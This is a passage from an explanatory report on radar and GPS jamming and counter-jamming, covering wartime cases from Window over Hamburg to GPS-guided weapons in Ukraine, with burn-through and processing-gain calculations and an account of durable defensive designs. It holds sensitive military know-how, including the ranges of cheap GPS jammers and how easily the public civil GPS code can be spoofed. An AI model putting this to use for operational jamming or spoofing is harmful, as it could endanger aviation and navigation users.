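The calculation assumed that all of the jammer's power fell within the radar's band, which requires the attacker to know the radar's frequency. Spot jamming concentrates the power on one narrow band, so the attacker needs a receiver that can find the radar's signal and a transmitter that can match its frequency. If the radar changes frequency, the jammer is left transmitting on a band the radar no longer uses.

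Barrage jamming covers a wide range of frequencies at once. The radar can't escape by changing frequency within that range, but most of the jamming never enters its receiver. Suppose the radar in the example receives a band 1 megahertz wide and could be anywhere within 100 megahertz. A jammer that covers the whole range puts only 1 of its 100 watts into the radar's band, and the burn-through range increases from 0.9 to 8.9 kilometers. Covering 1,000 megahertz increases it to 28 kilometers. The jammer would then need 100 kilowatts of continuous power to bring it back to 0.9 kilometers, more than any small aircraft could carry.

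A third method sweeps a narrow band of noise back and forth across the frequency range. Each radar receives the jammer's full power, but only part of the time.

Some wartime equipment let its users choose between spot and barrage jamming. One example was the US Army Air Forces' AN/APT-1, an airborne jammer described in a February 1945 survey reproduced on the website Lone Sentry. It worked between 95 and 210 megahertz, a range that covered most German early-warning radars.

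The defender can make both spot and barrage jamming harder. A network can use radars in widely separated bands, so that an attacker needs either many spot jammers or a very wide barrage. A single radar can also change frequency between pulses. Both steps reduce how much of the jammer's power interferes with the radar, though the laws by which the echo and the jamming weaken with distance stay the same. Spreading the signal itself over a wide band changes the balance between signal and jamming in a different way.

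### Where the jammer has to be

A jammer on the aircraft it protects is always in the right direction, because the radar has to point at the aircraft to detect it. But many aircraft cannot carry the extra weight, and a separate jamming aircraft has to find a position that is both useful and safe.

Suppose the 100-watt jammer stays 100 kilometers from the radar while another aircraft flies in. That aircraft's echo grows sixteenfold each time its distance to the radar halves, but the jamming stays the same. If the jammer is directly behind the aircraft as seen from the radar, burn-through happens at 9.4 kilometers instead of 0.9. If the jammer is off to one side, its signal can enter only through the antenna's side lobes, directions outside the main beam where the antenna is still slightly sensitive. With side lobes a thousand times less sensitive than the main beam, burn-through happens at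 53 kilometers. Real stand-off jammers use more power and directional antennas to make up some of this loss.

Moving a jammer closer makes better use of its power but puts it at risk. JED's *EW 101 New EA Techniques Part 7* (2019), a tutorial in an electronic warfare magazine, describes escort jamming, in which the jamming aircraft flies within the formation. If the enemy shoots it down, the other aircraft have only their own jammers left. One compromise is to keep the jammer close to the line between the radar and the formation but beyond the range of the weapons the radar directs. This works only if the formation approaches from the expected direction.

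### Transmitting gives the jammer away

A jammer that hides its distance still reveals its direction. When the radar's antenna points at it, noise appears at every range, and the operator sees a bright line across the screen. The Federation of American Scientists chapter describes using a second radar elsewhere to triangulate the jammer, which is where the two radars' lines cross. Some missiles can also home in on the jamming signal, and against these, more power makes the jammer easier to hit.

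This risk shaped British plans in World War II. In 1942 Germany began fitting its night fighters with radar to find British bombers. According to Electronics World's *Electronic Countermeasures* (1959), the British ruled out putting a jammer in the bombers because it would have acted as a beacon for the fighters. They decided instead on a very powerful jammer on the English coast, pointed toward France, to jam the fighters' radar as they chased the bombers home. Work on it began in the United States in 1943. By the jamming equation, a small transmitter on each bomber would have needed less power, but the British chose a giant one on the ground to avoid giving the bombers away.

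Satellite navigation presents the attacker with the same problem. A GPS signal also travels only one way, so the radar equation does not apply, but it comes from about 20,000 kilometers away, and a nearby jammer can easily drown it out. The Aviationist's *Ukrainian JDAM-ERs Will Be Equipped With Home-On GPS Jam Seekers* (2024) reports that Russian jamming cut the effectiveness of Ukraine's GPS-guided Excalibur shells from 70 percent to 6 percent. TWZ's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers* describes the US Air Force's response, a contract worth about $23.6 million for seekers that steer glide bombs toward the jammer. A Russian crew can protect itself from such a bomb by switching off its jammer, but then the jammer no longer interferes with other GPS-guided weapons in the area.

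## The cycle of measure and countermeasure

The jamming equation compares one radar with one jammer at a single moment. Over a whole war both sides keep changing their equipment, so it also matters how fast each can answer the other. A countermeasure cycle runs from a new measure, through the countermeasure, to the repair. Its main quantities are:

- The time to the first countermeasure, counted from the day the measure enters use.
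- The time to repair, counted from the countermeasure until the defender has an answer.
- Peak effectiveness, which is how well the measure works before the attacker adapts, and adapted effectiveness, which is how well it works afterwards.

Together they give an average over the cycle:

*average effectiveness = (peak × time to countermeasure + adapted × time to repair) ÷ (total time)*

A hypothetical guided shell hits its target 60 percent of the time for three months, until a countermeasure cuts the rate to 10 percent. If restoring the original rate takes another three months, the shell averages 35 percent over the full cycle. If it takes one month, the average is 47.5 percent. To match that average with the three-month repair, the shell would need an initial hit rate of 85 percent.

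The side that moves second also has an advantage, because it can study what the other side has built and target its particular weakness, while the first side has to guess. Since the two sides take turns, this advantage passes back and forth, and the faster side holds it for longer.

### Window over Hamburg

By 1943 German night defense depended on radar at every stage. Long-range sets gave warning of a raid. Würzburg radars then tracked a bomber and a fighter so a ground controller could guide the fighter toward the bomber by radio. For the last few miles, the fighter used its own Lichtenstein radar. Würzburgs also aimed searchlights and guns.

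Window was the British code name for foil strips that hid bombers from the German Würzburg and Lichtenstein radars. O'Dell, an RAF officer, gives the wavelengths as 53.5 centimeters for the Würzburg and 61 for the Lichtenstein in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay on the night bombing campaign. Strips about 27 centimeters long were half the Würzburg's wavelength and close enough to half the Lichtenstein's to degrade both radars.

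Britain had Window, its radar-jamming foil, ready by early 1942 but did not use it for well over a year. The government feared that Germany would copy it and blind Britain's radars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007). Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, thought it foolish to assume that the Germans didn't already know the technique. Germany had in fact tested its own foil in 1942, and the results so horrified Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, that he banned further experiments, even on ways to resist it. Britain used the delay to make its radars less vulnerable, and Churchill approved Window for July 1943.

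The RAF was losing around 5 percent of its bombers per raid from June 1942, a rate that, according to its own studies, would wear down the force unacceptably within three months. Using Window a year earlier might have saved many of those crews, but it would not have saved all of them, because the Germans would have started adapting earlier too.

On the night of July 24–25, 1943, Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg and lost 12, or 1.5 percent. It had lost 7.2 percent in a raid on the city in similar weather a year before, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the usual loss on earlier Hamburg missions at 6 percent. At 6 percent, the RAF would have lost about 47 aircraft. If Window accounts for the whole difference, it saved some 35 bombers in one night. This took 92 million strips of foil and a crewman in each aircraft dropping a bundle a minute down a chute. The second raid of the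 1943 series started a firestorm that killed more than 40,000 people.

The Germans soon began to recover, and RAF losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent on the next three raids, all within ten days. Window hid each bomber but showed where the formation was going, so controllers stopped directing single fighters and broadcast a running commentary on the position of the foil cloud. Fighters flew into it and searched for bombers by eye. On August 17–18, just over three weeks after the first Hamburg raid, these tactics led to the loss of 7 percent of the RAF force attacking the rocket test site at Peenemünde, although bright moonlight also helped the fighters.

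New equipment took longer to introduce. The SN-2 fighter radar worked on frequencies that the existing strips did not affect, and most German night fighters had it by early 1944. RAF losses over Germany averaged 6.3 percent that January. On March 30–31, its worst night of the war, the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg.

Germany had found a way around Window for its fighters, but its gunners never regained the use of their radar in the same way. Window still jammed Germany's older radars about as well as before, and on ordinary nights it protected bombers from radar-guided guns. A week before Nuremberg, however, strong winds scattered both the bombers and their foil, and those guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

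Then an inexperienced German crew landed in Suffolk by mistake on July 13, 1944, with an SN-2 radar on board. The RAF found that a longer type of foil, which it had dropped on D-Day to simulate an invasion fleet, also worked against SN-2. Bomber Command was using it within days. From August 1944 to January 1945 it lost 1.3 percent of its aircraft on the main night raids.

O'Dell attributes that decline mainly to electronic warfare. By then Germany had also lost its forward radar sites in France and Belgium, and a lack of fuel had cut pilot training. His best evidence comes from mock raids that the RAF flew after the surrender against an intact German radar network in Denmark, still run by its German operators. In 11 trials, the operators never told a decoy raid from a real one. No fighters took part, so the trials tested only the radar network.

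### H2S and Naxos

H2S was a radar under a bomber's fuselage that showed the navigator coastlines, rivers and towns in the dark. In this example, the bomber crews were the defenders. The RAF first used H2S on January 30, 1943. At the start of February, a Stirling bomber carrying H2S came down near Rotterdam, and the Germans recovered the set. German research on such radars had barely begun. Göring said he had expected the British to be ahead, but had hoped Germany would at least be in the same race.

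The RAF kept using H2S, which had helped make its bombing more accurate. By April about 60 percent of the bombers the RAF sent out were bombing within three miles of their aiming point, up from under 30 percent before it introduced H2S and Oboe, a system that guided aircraft by signals from two ground stations in England.

Germany responded with Naxos, a receiver that could detect H2S transmissions from as far as 60 miles away. Night fighters carried it from November 1943, nine months after the crash. It let them follow a bomber's radar signal to the aircraft, though it did not interfere with the picture on the navigator's screen. Many crews left H2S on for the whole flight, partly because an added display warned them of aircraft coming up from below. German ground stations also picked up the transmissions, and at least once they were tracking a raid when it was only 40 miles from the British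 coast.

Bomber Command lost 1,047 aircraft from November 1943 to March 1944. Nobody can say how many of those losses Naxos caused, because in the same months German night fighters also received SN-2 radar, upward-firing cannon, and Flensburg, a receiver that homed in on the bombers' Monica tail-warning radar.

The British did not know about these devices until the German fighter landed in Suffolk. Tests showed that its Flensburg set could detect Monica from up to 130 miles away. About eight months after Naxos entered service, Harris had Monica removed from every bomber and restricted the use of H2S. This change required almost no equipment, but crews lost some of the radar's help.

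Germany had less success in spoiling the H2S picture itself. It built decoy sites in open country, with reflectors that imitated a town's radar echo. From November 1943 the RAF introduced a version of H2S with a sharper image. To deceive it, the Germans would have needed 500 reflectors per square mile, each aligned to within a third of a degree.

### The SA-6 in 1973 and 1982

Egypt and Syria used the SA-6, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system on tracked vehicles, against Israel in October 1973. The system's radar holds a continuous beam on the aircraft, and the missile steers toward the reflection. Israel's jammers suited older Soviet missiles, whose radars transmitted pulses on other frequencies. The jammers did little against the new beam, and cockpit warning receivers often failed to detect it. Pilots who dived to get below the missiles came within range of anti-aircraft guns.

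Israel lost about 100 aircraft in under three weeks. The SA-6, older missiles and guns all contributed, and there is no firm count of losses to the SA-6 alone. On the Egyptian front, ground troops rather than jammers brought relief by crossing the Suez Canal and overrunning missile sites on the far bank.

On June 9, 1982, Israel attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, most of them SA-6s. It sent drones ahead as decoys. The Syrian crews switched on their radars to engage them, which revealed the radars' locations and frequencies. Israel then jammed the radars and struck with artillery, bombs and missiles that home in on radar transmissions. By the usual count, it destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day without losing an aircraft to them. Syria sent up its fighters and lost about 80 over the next few days. The SA-6's great strength was its mobility, but Syria had left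 its batteries in the same places for months.

Almost nine years passed between the two battles. We can't tell how much of that time Israel needed to find an answer, because it had no occasion to use one on this scale in between. It had nothing adequate in 1973 and more than enough in 1982. Syria had the same nine years to change its own equipment and habits, but made poor use of them.

### Excalibur in Ukraine

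*The Invisible War*, from The Kyiv Independent, reports that Ukraine received its first GPS-guided Excalibur shells in March 2022 and that Russian jamming suddenly began making them miss in March 2023. Russia's truck-mounted Zhitel GPS jammer can reportedly transmit with 10 kilowatts and reach 30 kilometers, according to *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI.

In *Too Critical to Fail*, his written testimony to a US House Armed Services subcommittee, Daniel Patt (2024) said the fall from 70 to 6 percent happened within six weeks of Ukraine first using the shell. He credited the figures to Jack Watling, a researcher at RUSI. But when answering a question at the hearing on March 13, 2024, Patt said the fall took "a few months" (House Armed Services Committee, *Too Critical to Fail*, 2024, hearing transcript).

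Two press reports use other data. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments based on observed impacts. The New York Times reported on a study of nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* summarizes it.

| Account | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Length of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
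| Patt, written | 70% | 6% | 6 weeks |
| House Armed Services Committee, Patt's spoken answer | 70% | 6% | "a few months" |
| The Washington Post | over 50% in early 2023 | under 10% | several months |
| Online.ua | high of 55% | 7% in July 2023, 6% in August | January to August 2023 |

The accounts agree on the final hit rate. The 70 percent figure may describe 2022, before the study began, when gunners also found the shell very accurate. The six-week figure is harder to accept, because the shells worked for about a year after first use and the monthly figures suggest a decline over some seven months. Six weeks might cover the steepest part of the fall, but Patt's spoken version fits the other evidence better. The final rate is also uncertain, because Ukraine was firing far fewer shells by then and many landed unobserved.

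The cost of each successful hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, according to Online.ua. Ukrainian gunners stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped sending it.

Russia's costs are less clear. Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024) contrasts a shell costing up to $100,000 with GPS spoofers, which transmit false positions and which anyone can build from a programmable radio and free software. Russia instead had truck-mounted systems every six to nine miles along the front, though mainly to jam drones. Ukraine can locate and shell such jammers, and RUSI says the jammers also regularly disrupt Russia's own signals. Nobody can calculate a cost-exchange ratio for Excalibur without a price for the systems, their losses and the disruption.

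A second weapon, JDAM, went through more of the cycle. It is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, and Ukraine began using it in February 2023. According to The Washington Post, its hit rate dropped within weeks, and some bombs missed by three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer supplied a version more resistant to jamming in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, JDAM hit its target more than 60 percent of the time for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using it.

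Patt also estimated how long a radio lasts in Ukraine before its users must reprogram or replace it. He wrote about three months in his prepared testimony but, according to the transcript, said "about 3 weeks" at the hearing. The written figure is probably more reliable because he prepared it in advance and gave a source, but a fourfold difference on the same day means neither is precise. He also estimated that a new weapon stays at its peak for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, which is roughly right for JDAM but far too short for Excalibur.

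### Speed, secrecy and capture

The table lists these cycles alongside three others from the bombing war: Oboe, SN-2 and Gee, a British radio navigation system that Germany could jam by August 1942.

| Measure | Countermeasure | Time to countermeasure | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| German radar-guided night defense | Window | Ready by early 1942, used July 1943 | 3 weeks for new tactics, about 6 months for a new radar |
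| Gee | Jamming | 5 months | No full repair; the RAF added other systems |
| H2S | Naxos | 9 months | 8 months |
| Oboe | Jamming | 13 months | Almost none |
| SN-2 | Longer foil | Under a year; days after capture | No lasting repair before the war ended |
| SA-6 | Drones, jamming and strikes | Almost 9 years | None during the battle |
| Excalibur | GPS jamming | About a year | None in 2023 |
| JDAM | GPS jamming | Weeks | About 3 months, then countered again within 2 |

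The times to the first countermeasure are mostly poor estimates of how long it took to invent one. Britain had Window long before it dropped any. Russia had been spoofing GPS in Ukraine since at least 2018. But The Kyiv Independent notes that Russia's advantage in electronic warfare had little effect early in the invasion and grew once the front line settled and jammers could stay in place. A measure may look robust for a year only because nobody has yet used a known countermeasure against it.

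Repair times depend more on preparation. The RAF expected Germany to jam Oboe and had versions on other wavelengths ready. When the jamming began to work in January 1944, it cut Oboe's hit rate from 90 percent to less than 25 percent, and the RAF switched wavelengths at once. The RAF also kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, which fooled the Germans for more than six months. By contrast, Göring had banned experiments with foil, so German radar crews had no countermeasure on the night it was first used against them.

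Patt estimates that drone units in Ukraine that can rewrite their own software are about 50 percent effective, while those that wait for a company to do it struggle to reach 20 percent. He was urging Congress to speed up military software, so he had reason to choose a striking contrast, and units with their own programmers may be better in other ways too. Still, the formula for average effectiveness predicts a gap in this direction.

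Secrecy helped most when it covered what one side had learned about the other. Hiding Window from Germany protected very little, because Germany had foil of its own. Germany gained months of interceptions by hiding Naxos, Flensburg and SN-2 from Britain, since RAF crews kept transmitting without knowing that Germany was listening. Deciding whether to disclose a jailbreak involves a similar choice, because a developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about.

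Capturing equipment ends that kind of secrecy at once, but how much time it saves depends on what the captor already has. The British could counter SN-2 within days because they had suitable foil in stock. The Germans had tried for months to jam Oboe without much success, but were jamming it effectively within a week of recovering a set from a downed aircraft. H2S was harder for them to counter because they first had to master a technology that was new to them. Russia could counter Excalibur without capturing a shell because GPS frequencies are public.

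### The selection problem

These episodes are famous because something went dramatically wrong for one side. Historians have little to write about a radar that worked adequately for ten years, or a jammer that failed and went back to the workshop. An average cycle length calculated from the table would therefore probably be too short, and the drops in effectiveness it shows are probably steeper than usual.

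Ukraine began receiving the GBU-39, a small GPS-guided bomb, in November 2023. Nearly 90 percent of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets, according to assessments that The Washington Post obtained. A version that the US adapted for launch from the ground failed, partly because of jamming. Defense One put that failure in a headline, while the success of the air-dropped version takes up a few lines near the end of a long article about weapons that Russia had defeated.

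Many of the people who report these failures also want them fixed. Ukrainian officials discussed their assessments with reporters in the hope of getting better weapons, so they had less reason to bring up weapons that worked. They expected those weapons to become less effective within a year too. A fair test of cycle length would start from a full list of the sensors and links that armies fielded, and count how many failed, how soon, and how many still worked when armies retired them. Without such a list, the evidence shows that a cycle can take weeks, but not that it usually does.

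## Defensive designs that lasted in electronic warfare

Armies still rely on radar, radio and satellite navigation after eighty years of jamming, so some defenses must have lasted better than the famous failures suggest. This section counts a design as lasting if it stayed useful after the other side knew how it worked and had adapted to it. Attackers can get around all five designs described here, but doing so usually takes extra power, equipment or time, or exposes them to more risk.

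### Keyed spreading and frequency hopping

A spread-spectrum radio sends its signal over a much wider band than the message needs, in a pattern set by a code or key. In the version GPS uses, the transmitter multiplies each bit of the message by a long sequence of plus and minus ones, called chips. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same sequence and adds up the results. When the two sequences line up, matching chips multiply to plus one, so every chip of the wanted signal adds to the total. Interference matches the sequence only by chance, so most of it cancels out.

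With *N* chips per bit, the wanted signal's amplitude grows *N*-fold and its power *N*²-fold. The power of random interference grows only *N*-fold. The signal therefore gains a factor of *N* over the interference, which engineers call the processing gain:

*processing gain = bandwidth ÷ data rate*

Engineers usually express this gain in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. GPS sends its navigation data at 50 bits per second. The civil code runs at 1.023 million chips per second, which is roughly the signal's bandwidth. Each bit is therefore spread over 20,460 chips, for a gain of about 43 decibels. The military code runs ten times as fast, for a gain of about 53 decibels.

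Frequency hopping gets a similar benefit by moving a narrow signal around a wide band. Bluetooth uses one of 79 channels at a time, according to the 2021 survey *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks*. A jammer that cannot predict the sequence must either split its power among all 79 channels or concentrate on a few and miss most of the hops.

A radar that changes frequency at random from pulse to pulse forces the same choice on the jammer. In the earlier burn-through example, making the 100-watt jammer cover 100 times the radar's band raised the range from about 0.9 kilometers to 9, because the range grows with the square root of the widening. The attacker would need 10 kilowatts to bring it back to 0.9. The defender needs a radar that can tune across 100 megahertz, but no extra power. To get the same improvement from power alone, the defender would have to raise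 the radar's pulses from 100 kilowatts to 10 megawatts.

However, spreading a signal uses more spectrum, which is limited. A Bluetooth link uses one of its 79 channels at a time and leaves the other 78 idle. In 1995 the US National Academies considered a much wider GPS signal that might have added another 10 decibels of jamming resistance. It would have needed 100 to 200 megahertz of spectrum, which would have required moving to frequencies of about 3 gigahertz or higher.

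### Why a cheap jammer can still beat GPS

GPS signals are so faint when they arrive that, even without jamming, about 20 of the 43 decibels of gain are needed to lift them out of ordinary noise. *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a slide presentation on the website of the UN's space office (UNOOSA), explains that a 50-watt satellite transmitter has to cover 38 percent of the Earth's surface. The guaranteed minimum signal power at the receiver is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Across the civil band, the receiver's own electronic noise is roughly a hundred times stronger.

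Suppose a 0.2-watt jammer is in clear view one kilometer away and radiates evenly in all directions. The same antenna then picks up about 10⁻¹⁰ watts of jamming, nearly 700,000 times the power of the GPS signal. Dividing by the processing gain of 20,460 still leaves the jamming 33 times stronger. On this rough calculation, the jamming and the signal are equal at 5.7 kilometers for the civil code and 1.8 kilometers for the military one. Buildings and hills would shorten both distances, while a receiver that needs its signal well above the jamming would lengthen them. Spreading the signal ten times as widely cuts the jammer's reach to about a third, but the attacker can restore it by raising the jammer's power to 2 watts.

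Jammers of this size are on sale. In *Know Your Enemy*, Mitch, Dougherty and colleagues tested 18 civil models that cost from a few tens of dollars to several hundred. Sellers advertised ranges of a few meters to several tens of meters, but the real ranges were significantly greater. The article's introduction describes a truck that carried a $33, 200-milliwatt jammer past Newark airport every day in 2009, causing outages in one of the US aviation authority's receivers.

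Receivers can resist jamming better by using several antennas. Jamming from one transmitter arrives from one direction, so a receiver can combine its antennas' signals to cancel nearly everything from that direction. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) describes a receiver that uses the jamming's directional pattern to identify it and filter it out while searching for the satellites. The 2021 survey cites an airborne prototype that suppressed jamming by up to 38 decibels, which would shrink the 5.7 kilometers in the example to about 70 meters. An attacker can respond by placing several jammers in different directions, since an array of N antennas can generally cancel at most N − 1 jammers.

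The key matters as much as the bandwidth. The civil GPS code is public, so anyone can broadcast a matching signal. Spoofing takes little power because the receiver gives the forgery the same processing gain as the real signal. The military signal is encrypted, so an attacker without the key cannot generate a match and has to jam with noise instead, against which the receiver has its full 53 decibels of processing gain.

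### Several sensors and several bands

A jammer built for one frequency band does little in another, so a defender can watch the same sky with radars in two or more bands. From the late 1960s, Britain's main air defense stations used both the Type 85 radar, which had a wavelength of 10 centimeters, and the Type 84, which had a wavelength of 23 centimeters. The Type 84 was useful even without jamming, because longer waves pass through rain more easily.

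Two engineers from the British radar maker Marconi describe a cheaper way to get several radar bands in an account on the website Marconi Radar History. Their S600 series, announced in 1967, let customers combine radars in three bands, and the engineers say this variety helped to defeat jamming. The company spent just over £1 million developing the whole series, which shows that a defender could get several bands without an enormous development program. It sold more than £100 million worth in over twenty countries, but customers had other reasons to buy the series, such as its mobility, so the sales don't prove that the anti-jamming features worked.

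Each frequency band that an attacker has to jam adds weight to every aircraft. Britain's Vulcan bombers needed one jammer for Soviet early-warning radars, another for the radars that guided missiles, and a third for voice radio. The equipment came in sealed drums of around 200 pounds each, and the later Vulcans carried nine. The first Vulcans could not generate enough electricity for a full set.

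The benefit of using several sensors depends on whether they fail independently. If an attacker can blind each radar 30 percent of the time and the failures are independent, two radars are both blind 9 percent of the time, and three are all blind 2.7 percent of the time. But if one countermeasure works on all of them, the figure stays at 30 percent. Germany's Würzburg and Lichtenstein radars used different wavelengths in 1943, but the wavelengths were so close that chaff strips of a single length degraded both.

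Sensors that use different frequencies can still share other weaknesses. The British network sent its radar data to one unprotected control center at West Drayton, near London, and relied on microwave links that an enemy could jam. By the time the center was working properly, in 1973, planners expected a war to start with conventional bombing. An enemy could have disabled the network by bombing that building, without jamming either radar band.

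### Britain's answer to the carcinotron

The carcinotron, a fast-tuning tube that once seemed likely to make ground radar obsolete, became public in November 1953. British engineers bought one and installed it in a transport aircraft named Catherine. When Catherine flew against the Type 80, the RAF's newest radar, the carcinotron covered the display with noise, even while the aircraft was still below the radar's horizon. Operators could see other aircraft only if those aircraft were at least 20 miles to one side of Catherine.

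The Type 80 radar could not avoid jamming by changing frequency because it made its pulses with a magnetron, a tube whose physical dimensions fix its frequency. The Type 85 used klystrons, which amplify whatever signal they are fed, so it could change frequency at random within a 500-megahertz range from one pulse to the next.

British planners estimated that a carcinotron jammer produced about 5 kilowatts, or 10 watts per megahertz when spread over 500 megahertz. Engineers had calculated that, with a larger radar that Britain canceled, a bomber 200 miles away would reflect a little over 11 watts per megahertz, just enough to burn through the jamming. The Type 85 used that radar's electronics, with twelve transmitters of 4.5 megawatts each, but had a smaller antenna.

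A separate system, nicknamed Winkle, located aircraft by their own jamming. Triangulation from two stations works for one jammer, but with two jammers the bearings cross at four points, two of them false. With ten jammers there are 100 crossings, 90 of them false. The RAF expected mass raids in which most of the bombers would be jamming, so it needed a better method than two-station triangulation.

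Winkle located jamming aircraft by comparing the noise received at two stations about a hundred miles apart. A microwave link carried one station's signal to the other, where a correlator delayed one signal until it matched the other. Random noise from one aircraft never matches random noise from another, so signals from different aircraft produced no match. When signals did match, the delay gave the difference between the jammer's distances from the two stations. A delay of 100 microseconds means a difference of 30 kilometers. That difference places the aircraft on a curve, and its bearing from one station gives its position on the curve. In trials, the system correctly separated four jamming aircraft flying close together.

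Stronger jamming, which normally helps the attacker, made aircraft easier for Winkle to track. Steve Long, an RAF officer who helped run the system in 1980 and 1981, describes exercises against it in an account in Radar Pages' *Linesman and Mediator*. His team had to work hard to follow the RAF's own Canberra jets, but when an American B-52 bomber switched on its stronger jammers, "the system almost tracked it itself". Technicians who ran the equipment at the radar stations remember the B-52s the same way. But these were friendly crews jamming as the exercise required. A hostile crew that suspected its jamming was being tracked might have jammed in short bursts or taken turns with other aircraft.

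If an enemy facing both systems jammed, Winkle could locate him, and if he didn't, the Type 85 could detect him.

In January 1959, Britain's estimate for the network, including the radars, Winkle and the control centers, was £30 million. It rose at one point to £100 million. The government cut the plan to three main radar stations and one center, at about £60 million. The Type 85s entered service in 1967 and 1968, roughly fourteen years after Catherine's flights. NATO considered Winkle for its own radar network in the 1960s but, according to Marconi Radar History, dropped it after the first bids went well over budget. A cost-exchange ratio can't be calculated without a price for the Soviet jammers, but a bomber's jammers surely cost far less than a national network.

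The repair lasted, though. During the Falklands War in 1982, the Vulcans still carried Red Shrimp, a jammer based on the carcinotron, but the RAF considered it obsolete. Engineers had worked against noise jamming for two decades, and the anti-aircraft radars of the time could probably have detected the bombers through its jamming at close range. The crews borrowed American deception jammers and left Red Shrimp switched off.

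### Missiles that home on jamming

Finding a jammer is more useful if the defender can then destroy it. Some air-to-air missiles, including the American AMRAAM and the Russian R-77, normally track their target by radar but can steer toward the source of the jamming if it hides the target's radar echo. This technique, called home-on-jam, can be easier than normal tracking because the jamming signal travels only one way and so reaches the missile much stronger than an echo would. The American glide bombs for Ukraine that seek out GPS jammers work on the same principle.

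Home-on-jam puts the attacker's jammer at risk every time he uses it. He can switch it off when a missile approaches, or put it on something expendable, such as a decoy or an unmanned aircraft. If the jammer is cheap enough, destroying it costs the defender more than losing it costs the attacker. Nobody would fire a guided missile at a $33 jammer in a truck, but investigators did trace the one at Newark, and the driver reportedly faced charges. For a civilian, the prospect of arrest may be a stronger deterrent than the jammer's price.

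### Leaving the contested channel

Inertial guidance can't be jammed because it uses no radio signal. It measures a vehicle's own acceleration and rotation and calculates its position from those, but small errors build up. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the weapon is off by half a meter after 10 seconds, 18 meters after a minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten minutes.

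Weapons therefore often combine inertial guidance with GPS. The National Academies distinguished between weapons that fly straight at a target and drones that have to stay over an area. A bomb that loses GPS near the end of its fall can finish on inertial guidance with little loss of accuracy, while a drone that circles for ten minutes without GPS becomes inaccurate. To throw the bomb off, a jammer at the target has to block GPS earlier, when the bomb is farther away. Because the jamming signal travels only one way, doubling that distance takes four times the power. Jamming can still work if it reaches far enough, and the side doing the jamming can also move the target, since inertial guidance only takes the weapon to a fixed point.

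Fiber-optic drones in Ukraine use the same approach. The drone unwinds a thin glass fiber as it flies, and the fiber carries commands from the pilot and video back to him. In this report's terms, the pilot is the defender because he is keeping a link working. Wire-guided anti-tank missiles, which work on the same principle, have been in service for more than half a century.

Use of fiber-optic drones rose sharply in the fall of 2024, according to the think tank CEPA, especially in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had seized territory. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, puts their range at over 30 kilometers and says they helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable before it withdrew in March 2025. That summer, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded that Russia was ahead in the number of drones and the range of their uses, according to Euromaidan Press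 (2025). Russia benefited from close ties with China, the leading producer of optical fiber.

Ukraine has since bought fiber-optic drones in large numbers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) cites defense ministry figures of 374,000 delivered through the state procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92 percent of that number again by April 2026. Average monthly deliveries rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. The ministry was reporting on its own performance, and the count leaves out drones that units and volunteers bought themselves.

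Fiber has become much more expensive. 404 Media (2026) quotes a Ukrainian soldier, Dimko Zhluktenko, who wrote in May that the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from $300 to $2,500. He also said that soldiers were using fiber-optic drones less than before. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's deliveries, unless many of those drones were still in storage or his experience was not typical. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, explains that Ukraine winds its own spools but imports all the fiber, so it pays the world price, and data centers compete for the same supply. The increase worsens the cost exchange for the defender just as a Russian countermeasure would, although no countermeasure caused it.

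Armies facing fiber-optic drones have mostly gone back to physical protection. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, lists concealment, pump-action guns and nets over dugouts. The fiber also causes problems. In *A Revolution in Drone Warfare*, Roche (2026) describes watching an engineer near Kyiv test a new model in the rain while its thread caught in bushes, trees and weeds. A soldier told CEPA that discarded fiber sometimes wraps around the wheels of vehicles until they get stuck.

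Russian developers have also tried to extend the range. The Institute for the Study of War describes fiber-optic drones that relay signals for other drones up to 60 kilometers away. Those other drones presumably fly by radio for the last part, so jammers would again have a link to attack.

### Modes held in reserve and fast reprogramming

An enemy can record any transmission, including those made in peacetime exercises. Armed forces therefore keep some frequencies, pulse patterns and other settings, called wartime reserve modes, unused until they need them in war. When the enemy finds a countermeasure to the familiar signal, the defender switches to one the enemy has not yet studied.

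In an early example, the RAF switched Oboe to prepared wavelengths in January 1944. With two reserve modes that each last three months, the hypothetical guided shell from the previous section would keep its 60 percent hit rate for nine months instead of three, giving its makers more time to develop something new.

The defender has to build and maintain equipment he may never use, and he can't fully test it in the open without giving it away. When he switches to a reserve mode, the attacker has to intercept and analyze signals again, now during a war. But each mode surprises the attacker only once, and he may be able to guess it in advance from the size of an antenna or the limits of a transmitter. Public evidence is also thin because armed forces don't publish their reserve modes, so outsiders can't count how many failed when they were first used.

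Reprogramming means writing a new setting after the attack has appeared. It is slower than switching to a prepared mode, but defenders can keep doing it after their prepared modes run out. Patt's estimates for Ukrainian drone units suggest that it is worth having programmers close to the front. But reprogramming only works if the designers made the equipment adjustable. New software could have changed the pattern of frequencies in a klystron radar, but not the dimensions of a magnetron.

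### Designs that did not last

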